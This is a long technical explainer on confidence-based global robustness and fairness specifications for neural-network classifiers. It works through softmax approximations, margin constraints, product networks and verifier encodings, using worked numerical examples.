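# Confidence-Based Properties as Global Specifications for Neural-Network Classifiers

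## Classifier confidence, formal verification and why robustness cannot be demanded everywhere

A neural-network classifier is a program that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the fields of a loan application, and returns one label from a fixed set. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels fit a collection of examples. Researchers in neural-network verification try to prove mathematically that such a program obeys a stated rule, called a property or specification, on every input in some set, including the infinitely many inputs that nobody will ever test. Most of the rules proved so far cover small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. A global specification covers the whole input domain, usually a box that gives each input number its allowed range. In one family of global specifications, the classifier's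 confidence determines where the rule applies.

### From input to confidence

Most classifiers in this literature are ReLU networks, which pass their input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, possibly adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

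A toy network shows the arithmetic. Its hidden layer comes from Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, and has two inputs and two neurons:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Let classes A, B and C have the logits z₁ − z₂, z₂ and 3 − z₁. The input (2, 1) gives z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, so the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the network predicts A. The softmax function turns logits into numbers that look like probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which total 11.11, so the classes get 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Confidence is the largest of these, 66.5%. The margin between the top two logits is 1. For the input (1, 2), the second neuron's sum is −1, which ReLU sets to zero, so the logits become 3, 0 and 0, and confidence in A rises to 90.9%.

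Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three does not change its output. Doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the same prediction but raises its confidence from 66.5% to 86.7%. The formula does not ensure that predictions made with 66.5% confidence are right 66.5% of the time. If a class has a confidence above 0.5, no other class can tie with it, which is why several of the proofs in this field assume a confidence above 0.5.

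### Prove, refute or give up

A verifier takes a network f, a precondition P on inputs and a postcondition Q on outputs, and tries to decide whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). It looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time or precision and return no answer.

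A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves every true property and refutes every false one. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete because they replace the network's exact behaviour with a looser description that is easier to compute with. Some definitions differ: *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) calls a verifier sound if it reports satisfaction exactly when the property holds, and complete if it always terminates.

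The toy network shows how that goes wrong and how to fix it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 1, and we want to prove that z₁ + z₂ always stays below 2.5. Since z₁ is at most 2 and z₂ is at most 1, adding the separate bounds gives 3, and the proof fails. The suspected violation is a spurious counterexample, an artefact of the approximation. It would need x₁ + x₂ close to 2 and x₁ − x₂ close to 1 at the same time, which puts x₁ near 1.5, outside its range. Splitting the problem at the second neuron rules this out. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the sum equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. Where x₁ < x₂, the second neuron is off and the sum equals x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. The property therefore holds for all allowed inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this split-and-retry loop, called branch and bound, as the state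 of the art for refining approximate verifiers.

Even when a verification algorithm is sound, the software that implements it can give wrong answers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest that awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives nothing for a timeout, and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer. In the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, with one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool had 94 such results. One set of test problems exists only to catch these errors. Its designer built the networks from logic puzzles whose answers he already knew.

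### Nobody can write down what a cat is

In 1949 Alan Turing proved a small program correct by showing that it always stopped and returned the factorial of its input. He could do so because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, contrasts this with recognising a cat in an image, which has no such definition. People train networks for tasks like this because they cannot define them mathematically. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues that writing a proper specification over the input space by hand would be no easier than programming a solution to the task directly, and anyone who could do that would not need the network.

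Some networks avoid this difficulty because each of their inputs has a clear meaning. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise an aircraft how to turn when another one approaches. Their inputs are five measurements, including distance, angles and speeds, so engineers could write rules about them. Under one rule Albarghouthi describes, if an intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and moving slowly while the aircraft itself moves fast, the network's score for doing nothing must stay under 1,500 (the lowest-scoring action is the one advised). He adds that even here, writing the rules takes an expert, who may miss cases. No comparable rule exists for a photograph, because no range of values for a single pixel corresponds to a feature such as whiskers.

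Verifiers therefore check properties that do not mention the true label. The main one is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the output. Stating it requires a network, a distance and a tolerance, but no definition of the classes. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) recommends partial specifications of this sort, which are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a classifier that labels every cat as a dog can still be robust.

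### Local robustness

Fix one input x₀ and a tolerance ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε: class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀))

where |x − x₀| usually stands for the largest change to any single input number. For an image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 2/255 lets every pixel drift by two of its 255 brightness steps, all at once and in any combination.

Verifiers have become fairly good at proving local robustness. One benchmark in the 2026 competition came from a run on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its proposer trained a network to be robust and then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images with ε = 2/255. The network classified 83.54% of the images correctly. For 66.04% of all images, the prediction was correct and the verifier proved it stable. For 6.58%, the verifier was still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

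Such a result consists of 10,000 separate theorems, each covering one small box around one photograph. An image outside those boxes gets no guarantee. The images have 3,072 input numbers, so the boxes together fill less than one part in 10^5,500 of the input domain. That figure exaggerates the problem, since nearly all of the domain is meaningless noise. But users care about new photographs, and a new photograph will almost certainly differ from every test image by more than two brightness steps in at least one input number. An application could run the verifier on each new input if it can wait up to a quarter of an hour for an answer and tolerate sometimes getting none. Boetius and Leue give this sparse coverage as the reason for moving to global specifications.

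### Why the obvious global version fails

The natural next step is to free x₀, and require every pair of nearby inputs in the domain to agree:

for all x and y with |x − y| ≤ ε: class(f(x)) = class(f(y))

This is unconditional global robustness, and no useful classifier on a connected domain has it.

Suppose a classifier has a single input x between −3 and 3 and two classes with logits x and 0. It predicts the first class when x ≥ 0 and the second when x < 0. With ε = 0.1, the inputs 0.05 and −0.05 are close enough to count as a pair, but they receive different classes. A smaller tolerance does not help, since with ε = 0.001 the inputs 0.0005 and −0.0005 still violate the property. Moving the boundary would not help either, because there would be a violating pair on either side of the new one.

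The general argument does not depend on how the network works inside. Suppose inputs a and b get different classes. If the domain is a box, the straight line from a to b stays inside it and can be divided into steps no longer than ε. If the property held, the two ends of each step would share a class, so a and b would too. They do not, so at least one step violates the property. In the example, going from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1 takes 60 steps, and the step from −0.1 to 0 fails. Therefore, only a classifier that gives every input the same label satisfies the property. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues call such networks degenerate in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), and Boetius and Leue reach the same conclusion.

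Better training therefore cannot repair the failure. Nor is it a fault in the network, since a classifier that distinguishes two classes has to change its answer somewhere. The failure also occurs for digital images, whose pixels take only discrete brightness levels, because the same walk works in steps of 1/255 whenever ε is at least that large.

The argument depends on the domain being in one piece. If the example is limited to inputs from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, the property holds at ε = 0.1, because no two inputs within 0.1 of each other lie on opposite sides of the gap. Similarly, if realistic photographs of cats and of dogs formed widely separated regions, one could demand robustness within those regions and ignore the rest of the input space. The difficulty is defining the regions. Specialists call the set of inputs that a network will meet in practice the data manifold, and Cordeiro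 and colleagues point out that in most cases it has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples, which brings back local robustness and its gaps in coverage.

### Properties of two runs

Letting x₀ vary also changes the kind of property to verify. A verifier can refute local robustness at x₀ with one input that gets the wrong class, because the expected class is already known. To refute global robustness, it needs two inputs. In the example, the outputs for 0.05 and −0.05 are each acceptable alone, but together they violate the property. Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs of a program a hyperproperty, and a 2-safety property is one whose violations consist of two runs.

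The standard way to check a property that compares two runs of a network is to place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as a single larger network, the product network, which takes both inputs and returns both sets of logits. For the one-dimensional classifier, it takes the pair (x, y) and returns x, 0, y and 0. The verifier can then check an ordinary query, whether the domain contains a pair with |x − y| ≤ 0.1, x ≥ 0 and y < 0. The pair (0.05, −0.05) is a counterexample to the property. With more classes, the query splits into cases, one for each class the first copy might predict.

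Many verifiers accept only a box of inputs, so they cannot take the condition |x − y| ≤ ε directly. Boetius and Leue solve this by placing a small hand-built network before the two copies of the classifier. It receives x and a shift t, each from a box, and outputs x and x + t, with x + t clipped to the domain. A second hand-built network after the copies returns a number that is negative exactly when the pair violates the postcondition.

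Existing tools can in principle handle two-run properties, but the product network is twice the size, and its inputs range over the whole domain instead of a small box. The approximation is also looser if a tool bounds the two copies separately. In the example, each copy's first logit lies between −3 and 3, so separate bounds allow the two to differ by as much as 6, when the true limit is 0.1. Fukuda and colleagues therefore track the difference between corresponding neurons directly.

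The competition's original query language, VNN-LIB, could not refer to two applications of the same network, which made the question awkward to write down. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds this ability, and every benchmark in the competition's main track this year used the new format. Few of those benchmarks cover the whole domain, though. One exception concerns controllers with two to six state variables. According to its proposers, most other benchmarks cover small disturbances around data points or only part of the state space.

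### Ways out

One repair keeps the two-run form and adds a condition on confidence. In the one-dimensional example, the violating pairs are all close to zero, and at ε = 0.1 no input in them is classified with more than 52.5% confidence. A rule that applies only above 60% therefore holds everywhere for this classifier. Other classifiers can still violate it. If the logits are changed to 100x and 0, the inputs 0.05 and −0.05 get opposite labels with 99.3% confidence each. Athavale and colleagues brought this idea to neural networks in 2024. It has a stricter form, which applies when at least one of the two predictions is confident, and a looser form, which applies only when both are.

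Another option is to compare the network with a second model on the same input. This requirement can hold even at a decision boundary, since two networks can in principle change class at the same place. Agreement on every possible input is still a very strong demand, and Albarghouthi thinks it highly unlikely in practice. A confidence condition can again weaken the demand. The second model can also supply a missing definition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a separate network to recognise stop signs, so that a rule about how the network under test steers the car can refer to the separate network's output.

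Another option is to constrain the scores instead of the class. Fukuda and colleagues define global robustness as a limit on how much an output may change when the input changes by at most ε. The one-dimensional classifier meets such a limit across its whole domain, including at the decision boundary, because changing the input by 0.1 changes the logit by exactly 0.1. A related approach, which Boetius and Leue also formalise, adds a class meaning "not robust here" and exempts inputs assigned to that class from the robustness requirement.

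The last option is to prove robustness over less than the whole domain, either on selected regions or by dividing the domain into pieces and comparing inputs only within each piece. Earlier work on fairness divided the domain by categorical inputs, which take one of a few separate values. Athavale and colleagues object that this does not allow continuous inputs alone to change the class, although any ordinary robustness property must allow such changes.

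## How softmax confidence is turned into constraints a verifier can check

Checking a rule that applies only above a confidence threshold κ requires testing whether an input's confidence reaches κ. This test involves softmax's exponentials, which most verifiers cannot handle. The rest of the rule can be written in terms of the logits, because softmax preserves their order and the class with the highest logit therefore has the highest confidence.

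Marabou, the verifier that Athavale and colleagues extended for their 2024 method, searches for neuron values that satisfy a list of constraints, using a variant of the simplex algorithm from linear programming. As is typical of verifiers, the constraints it accepts are all piecewise linear. They can be linear equations or inequalities, maximums, absolute values, ReLUs, or choices between linear constraints. The exponential in softmax curves everywhere, so no finite set of linear pieces can reproduce it exactly.

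Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks* that each softmax output depends on every logit, whereas a verifier can approximate an activation function such as ReLU one neuron at a time. Most earlier verifiers accepted only requirements that were linear in the outputs. Qin and colleagues enclosed the possible values of a non-linear requirement in a convex set and searched that set for violations, a method that is sound but incomplete. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, later derived curved bounds on softmax that are tighter than earlier linear ones. These bounds suit tools that already solve convex optimisation problems, and they help where a softmax value feeds into further calculation, as it does inside transformers. A confidence threshold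 is easier to handle because the verifier only has to compare softmax with one fixed number.

### A sigmoid in 35 segments

The 2024 method starts by rewriting softmax. Suppose there are n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, and we want the confidence in class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e to the power zᵢ gives

softmaxᵢ = Sig(zᵢ − L), where Sig(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and L = ln(sum of e^zⱼ over all j ≠ i)

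Sig is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. L is the log-sum-exp of the rival logits, a smooth approximation of their maximum. In the toy network with logits 2, 1 and 0, L for class A is ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313. The sigmoid of 2 − 1.313 is 0.665, the same 66.5% as before.

The formula now has two curved parts, and the method flattens them separately. For the log-sum-exp, let M be the highest rival logit. The sum contains e^M and has n − 1 terms, none larger than e^M, so

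M ≤ L ≤ M + ln(n − 1)

L is close to the left end when one rival dominates the others, and equals the right end when all the rivals tie. Since the sigmoid is increasing, this encloses the confidence:

Sig(zᵢ − M − ln(n − 1)) ≤ softmaxᵢ ≤ Sig(zᵢ − M)

For the toy network, the lower and upper bounds are 57.6% and 73.1%, and the true confidence is 66.5%. The preprint of the 2024 paper has a sign error in the lower bound. It prints plus ln(n − 1) instead of minus, which would give 84.5% here, well above the true value. The paper's proof of its error bound uses the minus sign, so the mistake does not affect the theorem. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) restates the lower bound with the correct sign.

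Athavale and colleagues approximate the remaining function, the sigmoid, with straight segments. They place these using the Remez algorithm, a standard procedure for keeping the largest error small. They allow a sigmoid error δ of 0.005, which takes 35 segments. Marabou has no "if" construct for picking the correct segment, so they select it with maxima and minima. The left half of the curve bends upwards, so the correct segment there is always the highest, while the right half bends downwards, so the correct segment there is the lowest. To get the whole curve, they cap the left half at 0.5, keep the right half at or above 0.5, add the two and subtract 0.5.

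The approximate confidence is the lower bound, computed with the segmented sigmoid and reduced by δ. It can fall short of the true confidence by at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

The first term is the largest possible gap between the two sigmoid bounds. If m = e^(−margin), the gap is 1/(1 + m) − 1/(1 + (n − 1)m), which peaks at m = 1/√(n − 1). With five classes, the peak is at a margin of 0.693, where the confidence can be anywhere between 33.3% and 66.7%.

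At δ = 0.005, the error bound is 0.010 for two classes, 0.182 for three and 0.343 for five. With two classes there is only one rival class, so the log-sum-exp is exact and the only error is the sigmoid's 2δ. The paper's discussion leaves out this 2δ, so it gives no error for two classes and 0.171 for three.

To keep its proofs sound, the method lowers the threshold by the error bound. To prove a property for all inputs with confidence above 0.9 in a three-class network, it proves the property wherever the approximate confidence exceeds 0.718. This covers every input whose true confidence is above 0.9, but also many whose true confidence is 0.9 or less. In the 2024 experiments, these extra inputs left a range of thresholds undecided for a three-class network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending.

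The soundness theorem also requires the approximate confidence to be above 0.5. The lowered threshold guarantees this only if κ is at least 0.5 plus the error bound, which is 0.843 for five classes. For ten classes the error bound is 0.510, so even κ = 1 is too low. Athavale and colleagues limit the method to networks with two to five outputs because the error grows with the number of classes.

### One inequality for each rival class

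Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, found a much simpler constraint. Suppose class i has confidence at least κ, with κ between 0.5 and 1. Multiplying out the softmax fraction and moving the e^zᵢ terms to one side gives

(1 − κ) · e^zᵢ ≥ κ · (sum of e^zⱼ over all j ≠ i)

Every term in the sum is positive, so the inequality still holds if all the rivals but one are dropped. Taking logarithms then gives, for each rival j,

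zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(κ/(1 − κ))

The logit of a confident class must exceed every other logit by at least a fixed margin. This margin is zero at κ = 0.5, ln 9 (about 2.197) at κ = 0.9, and about 4.595 at κ = 0.99. The formula is undefined at κ = 1, but this doesn't matter because finite logits never produce a confidence of exactly 1.

These are n − 1 linear inequalities, with no segments and no sigmoid. Because κ is fixed in advance, a verifier can replace the check that Sig(x) reaches 0.9 with a check that x reaches 2.197. The 2024 paper came close to this, since requiring its upper bound on the confidence, Sig(zᵢ − M), to reach κ gives exactly the margin formula. But it used the lower bound instead, and had to lower the threshold to compensate.

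Teuber and colleagues check whether two networks agree by solving linear programs. These programs already require the first network's score for its chosen class to exceed its score for every other class by at least t. Adding a confidence condition only changes t from zero to ln(κ/(1 − κ)).

The formula is exact for two classes. Athavale and colleagues (2026) apply it to a classifier with logits x and 0, which becomes 75% confident in one class at x = ln 3 (about 1.099) and in the other at x = −ln 3. The formula also gives the 52.5% confidence in the earlier one-dimensional example, where the margin is 0.1.

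With more classes the implication runs one way only. A confidence of 90% guarantees a margin of 2.197 over every rival, but the margin does not guarantee the confidence. The worst case is a tie among all the rivals. With three classes and logits 2.197, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 9, 1 and 1, and the confidence is 9/11, or 81.8%. With ten classes it is 9/18, or 50%. In general, the lowest confidence that the constraint admits is

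κ/(κ + (n − 1)(1 − κ))

A proof that uses the constraint therefore covers every input with confidence of at least κ, plus some inputs below κ. The proof is still sound, because a statement that holds for a larger set also holds for any part of it, but the extra inputs can make the proof fail. Suppose a ten-class network has an input with a margin of 2.3 over nine tied rivals, which gives it a confidence of 52.6%, and a neighbour within ε that gets a different class. A rule about predictions above 90% does not apply to this pair, but the verifier will still report it as a violation.

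Running the network on such a spurious counterexample and computing the real softmax easily exposes it. If the real confidence is below κ, the verifier has neither proved nor refuted the property. Splitting the domain into smaller pieces, the usual remedy for loose approximations, does not remove the counterexample, because the input exists, its logits are exact, and the looseness is in the constraint itself.

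### How the two methods compare

The table compares the 2024 method's error bound, which is the same at every threshold, with the lowest confidence that the margin formula allows at three thresholds.

| Classes | Error bound, Athavale and colleagues, δ = 0.005 | Lowest confidence admitted, Teuber and colleagues, κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.99 | κ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
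| 3 | 0.182 | 0.818 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.343 | 0.692 | 0.961 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0.917 | 0.991 |

For a fixed number of classes n, the margin formula's error shrinks as κ approaches 1, because each rival's maximum probability becomes so small that even n − 1 rivals at that maximum add up to very little. Close to κ = 1, the error is roughly (n − 2)(1 − κ).

The number of classes still matters. At κ = 1 − 1/n, the lowest confidence the constraint admits is exactly 50%. This value of κ is 0.9 for ten classes but 0.999 for a thousand, the number in a common version of the ImageNet image collection. With a thousand classes and κ = 0.99, the constraint admits inputs with a confidence as low as 9%. It remains sound, but a proof would have to cover many inputs that the network classifies with low confidence.

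Teuber and colleagues prove that the margin formula's error never exceeds the 2024 bound. At the worst threshold, the error is exactly (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², the first term of the older bound. For ten classes that threshold is 0.75, where the formula admits confidences as low as 0.25. The 2024 method lowers every threshold by this worst-case error plus 2δ, even though the error is smaller at other thresholds. Teuber and colleagues also object to combining two different kinds of error in a single shift, because the lower bound on softmax is sound on its own and only the segmented sigmoid needs a correction. Treating the two errors separately would make the older method more precise, though in their view still less precise than the margin formula.

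Afzal and colleagues also compare the approximations and conclude that which one is tighter depends on the threshold and the margin. However, their derivation mistakenly drops the ln(n − 1) term partway through, so the comparison by Teuber and colleagues is more reliable.

### When confidence is the requirement

So far, confidence has been a condition under which something else must hold. Other properties require proving a level of confidence. Afzal and colleagues show a picture of a ship that a network labels correctly with 96.17% confidence. After a small change to the pixels, the network still labels it "ship", but with 22.21% confidence. Ordinary robustness allows this drop. A stricter property could require the confidence to stay above 30%, but the margin formula cannot verify that, because a sufficient margin does not guarantee the required confidence.

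Their solution is a second, larger margin. If class i leads every rival by more than

ln(κ/(1 − κ)) + ln(n − 1)

then its confidence is above κ even if all the rivals tie. For ten classes and κ = 0.9, this margin is 4.394. Below 2.197 the confidence is certainly under 90%, and above 4.394 it is certainly over 90%. In between, it depends on the other logits. A lead of 3 means 69.1% confidence if all nine rivals tie, and 95.3% if only one of them counts.

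A verifier uses the smaller margin where confidence appears in a property's condition and the larger margin where it appears in a requirement. This keeps verification sound because it can only make conditions easier to meet and requirements harder to meet. Confidence-based robustness, in both its stricter and looser forms, uses confidence only in its condition, so it needs only the smaller margin. A property that limits how far the confidence may move in either direction needs both margins.

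Swapping the two thresholds can produce false proofs. If a verifier used 4.394 as the condition for 90% confidence, it would skip an input with a lead of 3 and a confidence of 95.3%, and could report a property as proved even though that input violates it. If it used 2.197 for the requirement, it would accept a confidence of 50% where 90% is required.

The larger margin is also imprecise. Guaranteeing at least 30% confidence in a ten-class network requires a lead of 1.350, but an input with a smaller lead may have a confidence as high as 79.4%. The verifier can therefore report a violation even when the confidence is well above 30%.

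### Getting the constraint into existing tools

Some verifiers don't accept every combination of linear constraints on the logits, even though such constraints are mathematically simple. For example, α,β-CROWN had no built-in support for the constraints Teuber and colleagues needed when they compared it with their own tool, so they added a final linear layer with n² outputs to do the arithmetic inside the network.

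Afzal and colleagues turn this trick into a general method, which covers a whole grammar of confidence properties. To check that several quantities are all at most zero, they pass each through a ReLU and add the results. The sum is zero exactly when every quantity is at most zero. For the toy network, a test for 90% confidence in class A would compute

max(0, 2.197 − zA + zB) + max(0, 2.197 − zA + zC)

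With logits 2, 1 and 0, the two terms are 1.197 and 0.197. Their sum is positive, so class A fails the test. The verifier only has to check this sum, and it can handle the extra ReLUs like any others in the network.

An "and" is true when its sum is zero, but an "or" over strict inequalities is true when its sum is positive. To nest an "and" inside an "or", the method therefore reverses the signal's meaning by subtracting it from a constant. This step has its own small tolerance, set to 0.0001 in the experiments. A proof on the extended network also holds for the original network, but a counterexample might not. In their experiments, Afzal and colleagues found no counterexamples that this encoding had made invalid.

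## The case for making every confident prediction stable

A classifier has to change its answer somewhere, and it ought to be unsure near the place where it does. Athavale and colleagues built their 2024 proposal on that expectation. A network may give two neighbouring inputs different classes if it is unsure about both, but a confident answer must survive every change within the tolerance. For a threshold κ and a tolerance ε, the rule is

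for all x and y in the domain: if |x − y| ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(y))

where conf is the confidence. Only x has to be confident. If the network puts y in another class with 40% confidence, the pair still violates the rule. Because of this imbalance, Athavale and colleagues now call the property asymmetric confidence-based robustness.

The rule requires every input within ε of a confident input to receive the same class, so confidence cannot exceed κ within ε of a decision boundary. For the one-dimensional classifier with logits x and 0, the lowest κ that satisfies the rule rises from 52.5% at ε = 0.1 to 81.8% at ε = 1.5. A larger ε requires either a higher threshold or a network whose confidence rises more slowly away from the boundary.

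The rule is attractive to users because they can see the network's confidence. Once the rule is proved, a user only has to read the confidence of a new input instead of running a verifier on it. If the confidence exceeds κ, no change within ε would alter the answer. The rule also helps when an attacker or a faulty sensor has already shifted the input by up to ε. If the shifted input gets a confident answer, the network would give the original the same answer, so the user doesn't need to know what the original was. The answer may still be wrong, and predictions with confidence at or below κ get no protection.

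### From spam filters to neural networks

The idea of making every confident prediction stable comes from computer security. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained detectors for Twitter spam accounts, spam links and websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. A spammer can change some features of an account, such as the length of its profile description, almost for free, but must pay to change others. To identify the expensive ones, the researchers collected prices from an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters sold for $1,598 on average, and those listed with longer names for $298. The researchers therefore treated name length as cheap to change only for names of five or more characters.

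The "high confidence" property requires that if the detector calls a sample malicious with a probability of at least 0.98, altering features that are easy for an attacker to change cannot change the verdict to benign. In the Twitter account experiment, the attacker could change any one of eight such features by any amount. The property still allows a confident "benign" verdict to change to "malicious".

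Chen and colleagues trained detectors to obey the property instead of checking finished ones. Their detectors were sums of if-then rules, not neural networks. A solver searched for a pair of inputs that violated the property, training adjusted the rules to remove the violation, and the cycle repeated until the solver proved that no violations remained. During training they enforced a simpler and stronger requirement, that no cheap change may lower the score by more than 3.89. A probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of 3.89, and the verdict changes at a score of zero, so a cheap change cannot lower the score enough to flip a confident verdict.

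The resulting detector caught 86.1% of spam accounts with 2.6% false alarms. An ordinary model built with XGBoost, a standard tool for decision trees, caught 87.0% with 2.3% false alarms, but it violated the property. Guaranteeing the property therefore lowered detection by about one percentage point. The median training time on this dataset was 29 hours, compared with a minute for the ordinary model.

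Athavale and colleagues changed three things. Their rule protects confident predictions of every class, limits how much inputs may change instead of letting a few vary without limit, and applies to neural networks that are already trained.

### Fairness under the same rule

The 2024 paper generalizes the rule by allowing any condition relating the two inputs to replace |x − y| ≤ ε. For robustness, each number in the input has its own tolerance. The distance between two values of a categorical attribute is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not.

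For fairness, the two inputs must differ in the sensitive attributes, such as gender or ethnicity, and stay within tolerance in all the others. Non-sensitive categorical attributes get a tolerance of 0.5, which forces them to be equal. A confident decision about one person must then apply to anyone who differs only in gender, for example, and perhaps slightly in income. As written, the formula requires every listed sensitive attribute to differ, so if a user lists both gender and ethnicity, the verifier never compares two people who differ only in gender. The experiments avoid this problem by testing one attribute at a time.

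Fairness doesn't always need a confidence condition. A network that ignores gender gives two otherwise identical people the same result everywhere, including at a boundary. But it can still violate the fairness property when the tolerance lets numerical attributes differ as well. For example, a network might approve loans for incomes of $50,000 or more and ignore gender. With a tolerance of $100, a man earning $50,050 and a woman earning $49,950 would violate the property, although gender played no part in the decision. Under the confidence condition, the pair doesn't count as a violation if the network's confidence is low for both people.

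### Why CertiFair and Fairify split the domain

Two earlier fairness verifiers divide the domain into parts and check each part separately. Athavale and colleagues say the verifiers split it by categorical attributes to avoid comparing inputs near decision boundaries, but the two original papers give different reasons.

A single violation anywhere makes a network globally unfair, so a plain "no" does not show how unfair it is. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) therefore divides the inputs into one part for each combination of categorical values and reports the percentage of parts without a violation. Networks trained in the ordinary way on four datasets scored between 1.77% and 47.22%. Checking only around the training examples would have made the networks look much fairer. On the Adult dataset, which records people's incomes, one network scored 89.25% by that local measure and 6.56%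 globally.

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, split the domain for speed. They collected 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, and Z3, a general-purpose solver, settled the fairness question for only one of them when given 30 hours per network. Splitting the domain did not help by itself, but many neurons always output zero within a small piece, and Fairify deletes those before it calls the solver. It settled 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each, and all 19 were unfair. Global searches of this kind can turn up unlikely people, such as an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week in one violation. Fairify splits numerical ranges as well as categorical ones. It leaves an attribute's range whole if the query allows that attribute to differ slightly between the two people being compared, so close pairs don't end up on opposite sides of a cut.

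So Athavale and colleagues misdescribe the purpose of the split, but their objection to the underlying property is sound. Khedr and Shoukry also tested a looser notion of similarity that lets numerical attributes differ a little. If those attributes vary continuously, the argument about walking from one class to another in small steps applies inside each part, and a part can pass only if everyone in it gets the same class. One Adult network, trained with a penalty for unfairness, passed on 100% of the parts with 82.34% accuracy. By this argument, it must ignore numerical attributes such as age and working hours and decide from the categorical ones alone. That might be acceptable for fairness, but it would be useless for robustness on images or sensor data, where all the inputs are continuous.

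A split by categories also puts two people who differ in one non-sensitive category in different parts, so the verifier never compares them, even if they get different classes. The confidence-based rule compares them if the user sets the tolerance for that category to at least 1.

### One query per class

Athavale and colleagues give Marabou the product network, with the approximate softmax at the end of each copy. They represent each neuron in each copy with its own pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output.

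Because Marabou searches for solutions, the method asks for a violation: two inputs within tolerance of each other, the first with confidence above κ, and different classes. If no such pair exists, the rule holds. But Marabou's language has no way to say "the class of x", which is the position of the largest output and not a value, and it has no "not equal" either. The method gets around this by running a separate query for each class i, with these constraints:

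- x and y are within tolerance of each other
- the largest output for x is above κ
- the largest output for x equals output i
- the largest output for y differs from output i

The method expresses the last line by trying "less than" and "greater than" in turn. Only "greater than" can be true, because a maximum is never less than any of its own entries.

In the earlier one-dimensional classifier, with ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.6, a solution to the query for the first class must have an x with confidence above 60%, so x must exceed 0.405. Every y within 0.1 of x is then above 0.305 and in the same class, so the query has no solution. By symmetry, the query for the other class has no solution either, so the rule is true. At κ = 0.52, x only has to exceed 0.080, and x = 0.09 and y = −0.01 violate the rule because they are in different classes.

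Raising the confidence threshold κ can only shrink the set of inputs the rule covers, so a rule that holds at one threshold holds at every higher one. The method can therefore use binary search to find the lowest provable threshold. It tries 0.5, then 0.75 if that fails, and keeps halving the remaining interval until it knows the threshold to the nearest 0.05. This lets a user ask how confident a network must be before its answers are stable, without guessing a threshold beforehand.

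### A gap in the soundness proof

By the soundness theorem, a proof for the approximated network also applies to the real one if the query lowers κ by the error bound and the approximated confidence of x is above 1/2.

The proof needs a confidence above 1/2 to show that both networks put x in the same class. Approximate scores never exceed the real probabilities, so a class with an approximate score above 1/2 also has a real probability above 1/2, and no other class can have a higher one. The proof then claims the same agreement for y, but this argument does not cover y because the rule sets no lower limit on its confidence, and its top classes may be close to a tie.

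The order of the scores fills most of this gap. The approximate score of a class is calculated by subtracting the highest logit among the other classes and ln(n − 1) from the class's own logit, then applying the segmented sigmoid. The difference between the two logits is positive for the winning class and negative for every other class, leaving exact ties aside. Subtracting the same constant from each difference keeps their order, and the segmented sigmoid never decreases because it combines rising lines using only maxima, minima and sums. The class with the highest logit therefore never gets a lower approximate score than another class, however unsure the network is. For three to five classes, its score is strictly the highest, so the two networks agree on y.

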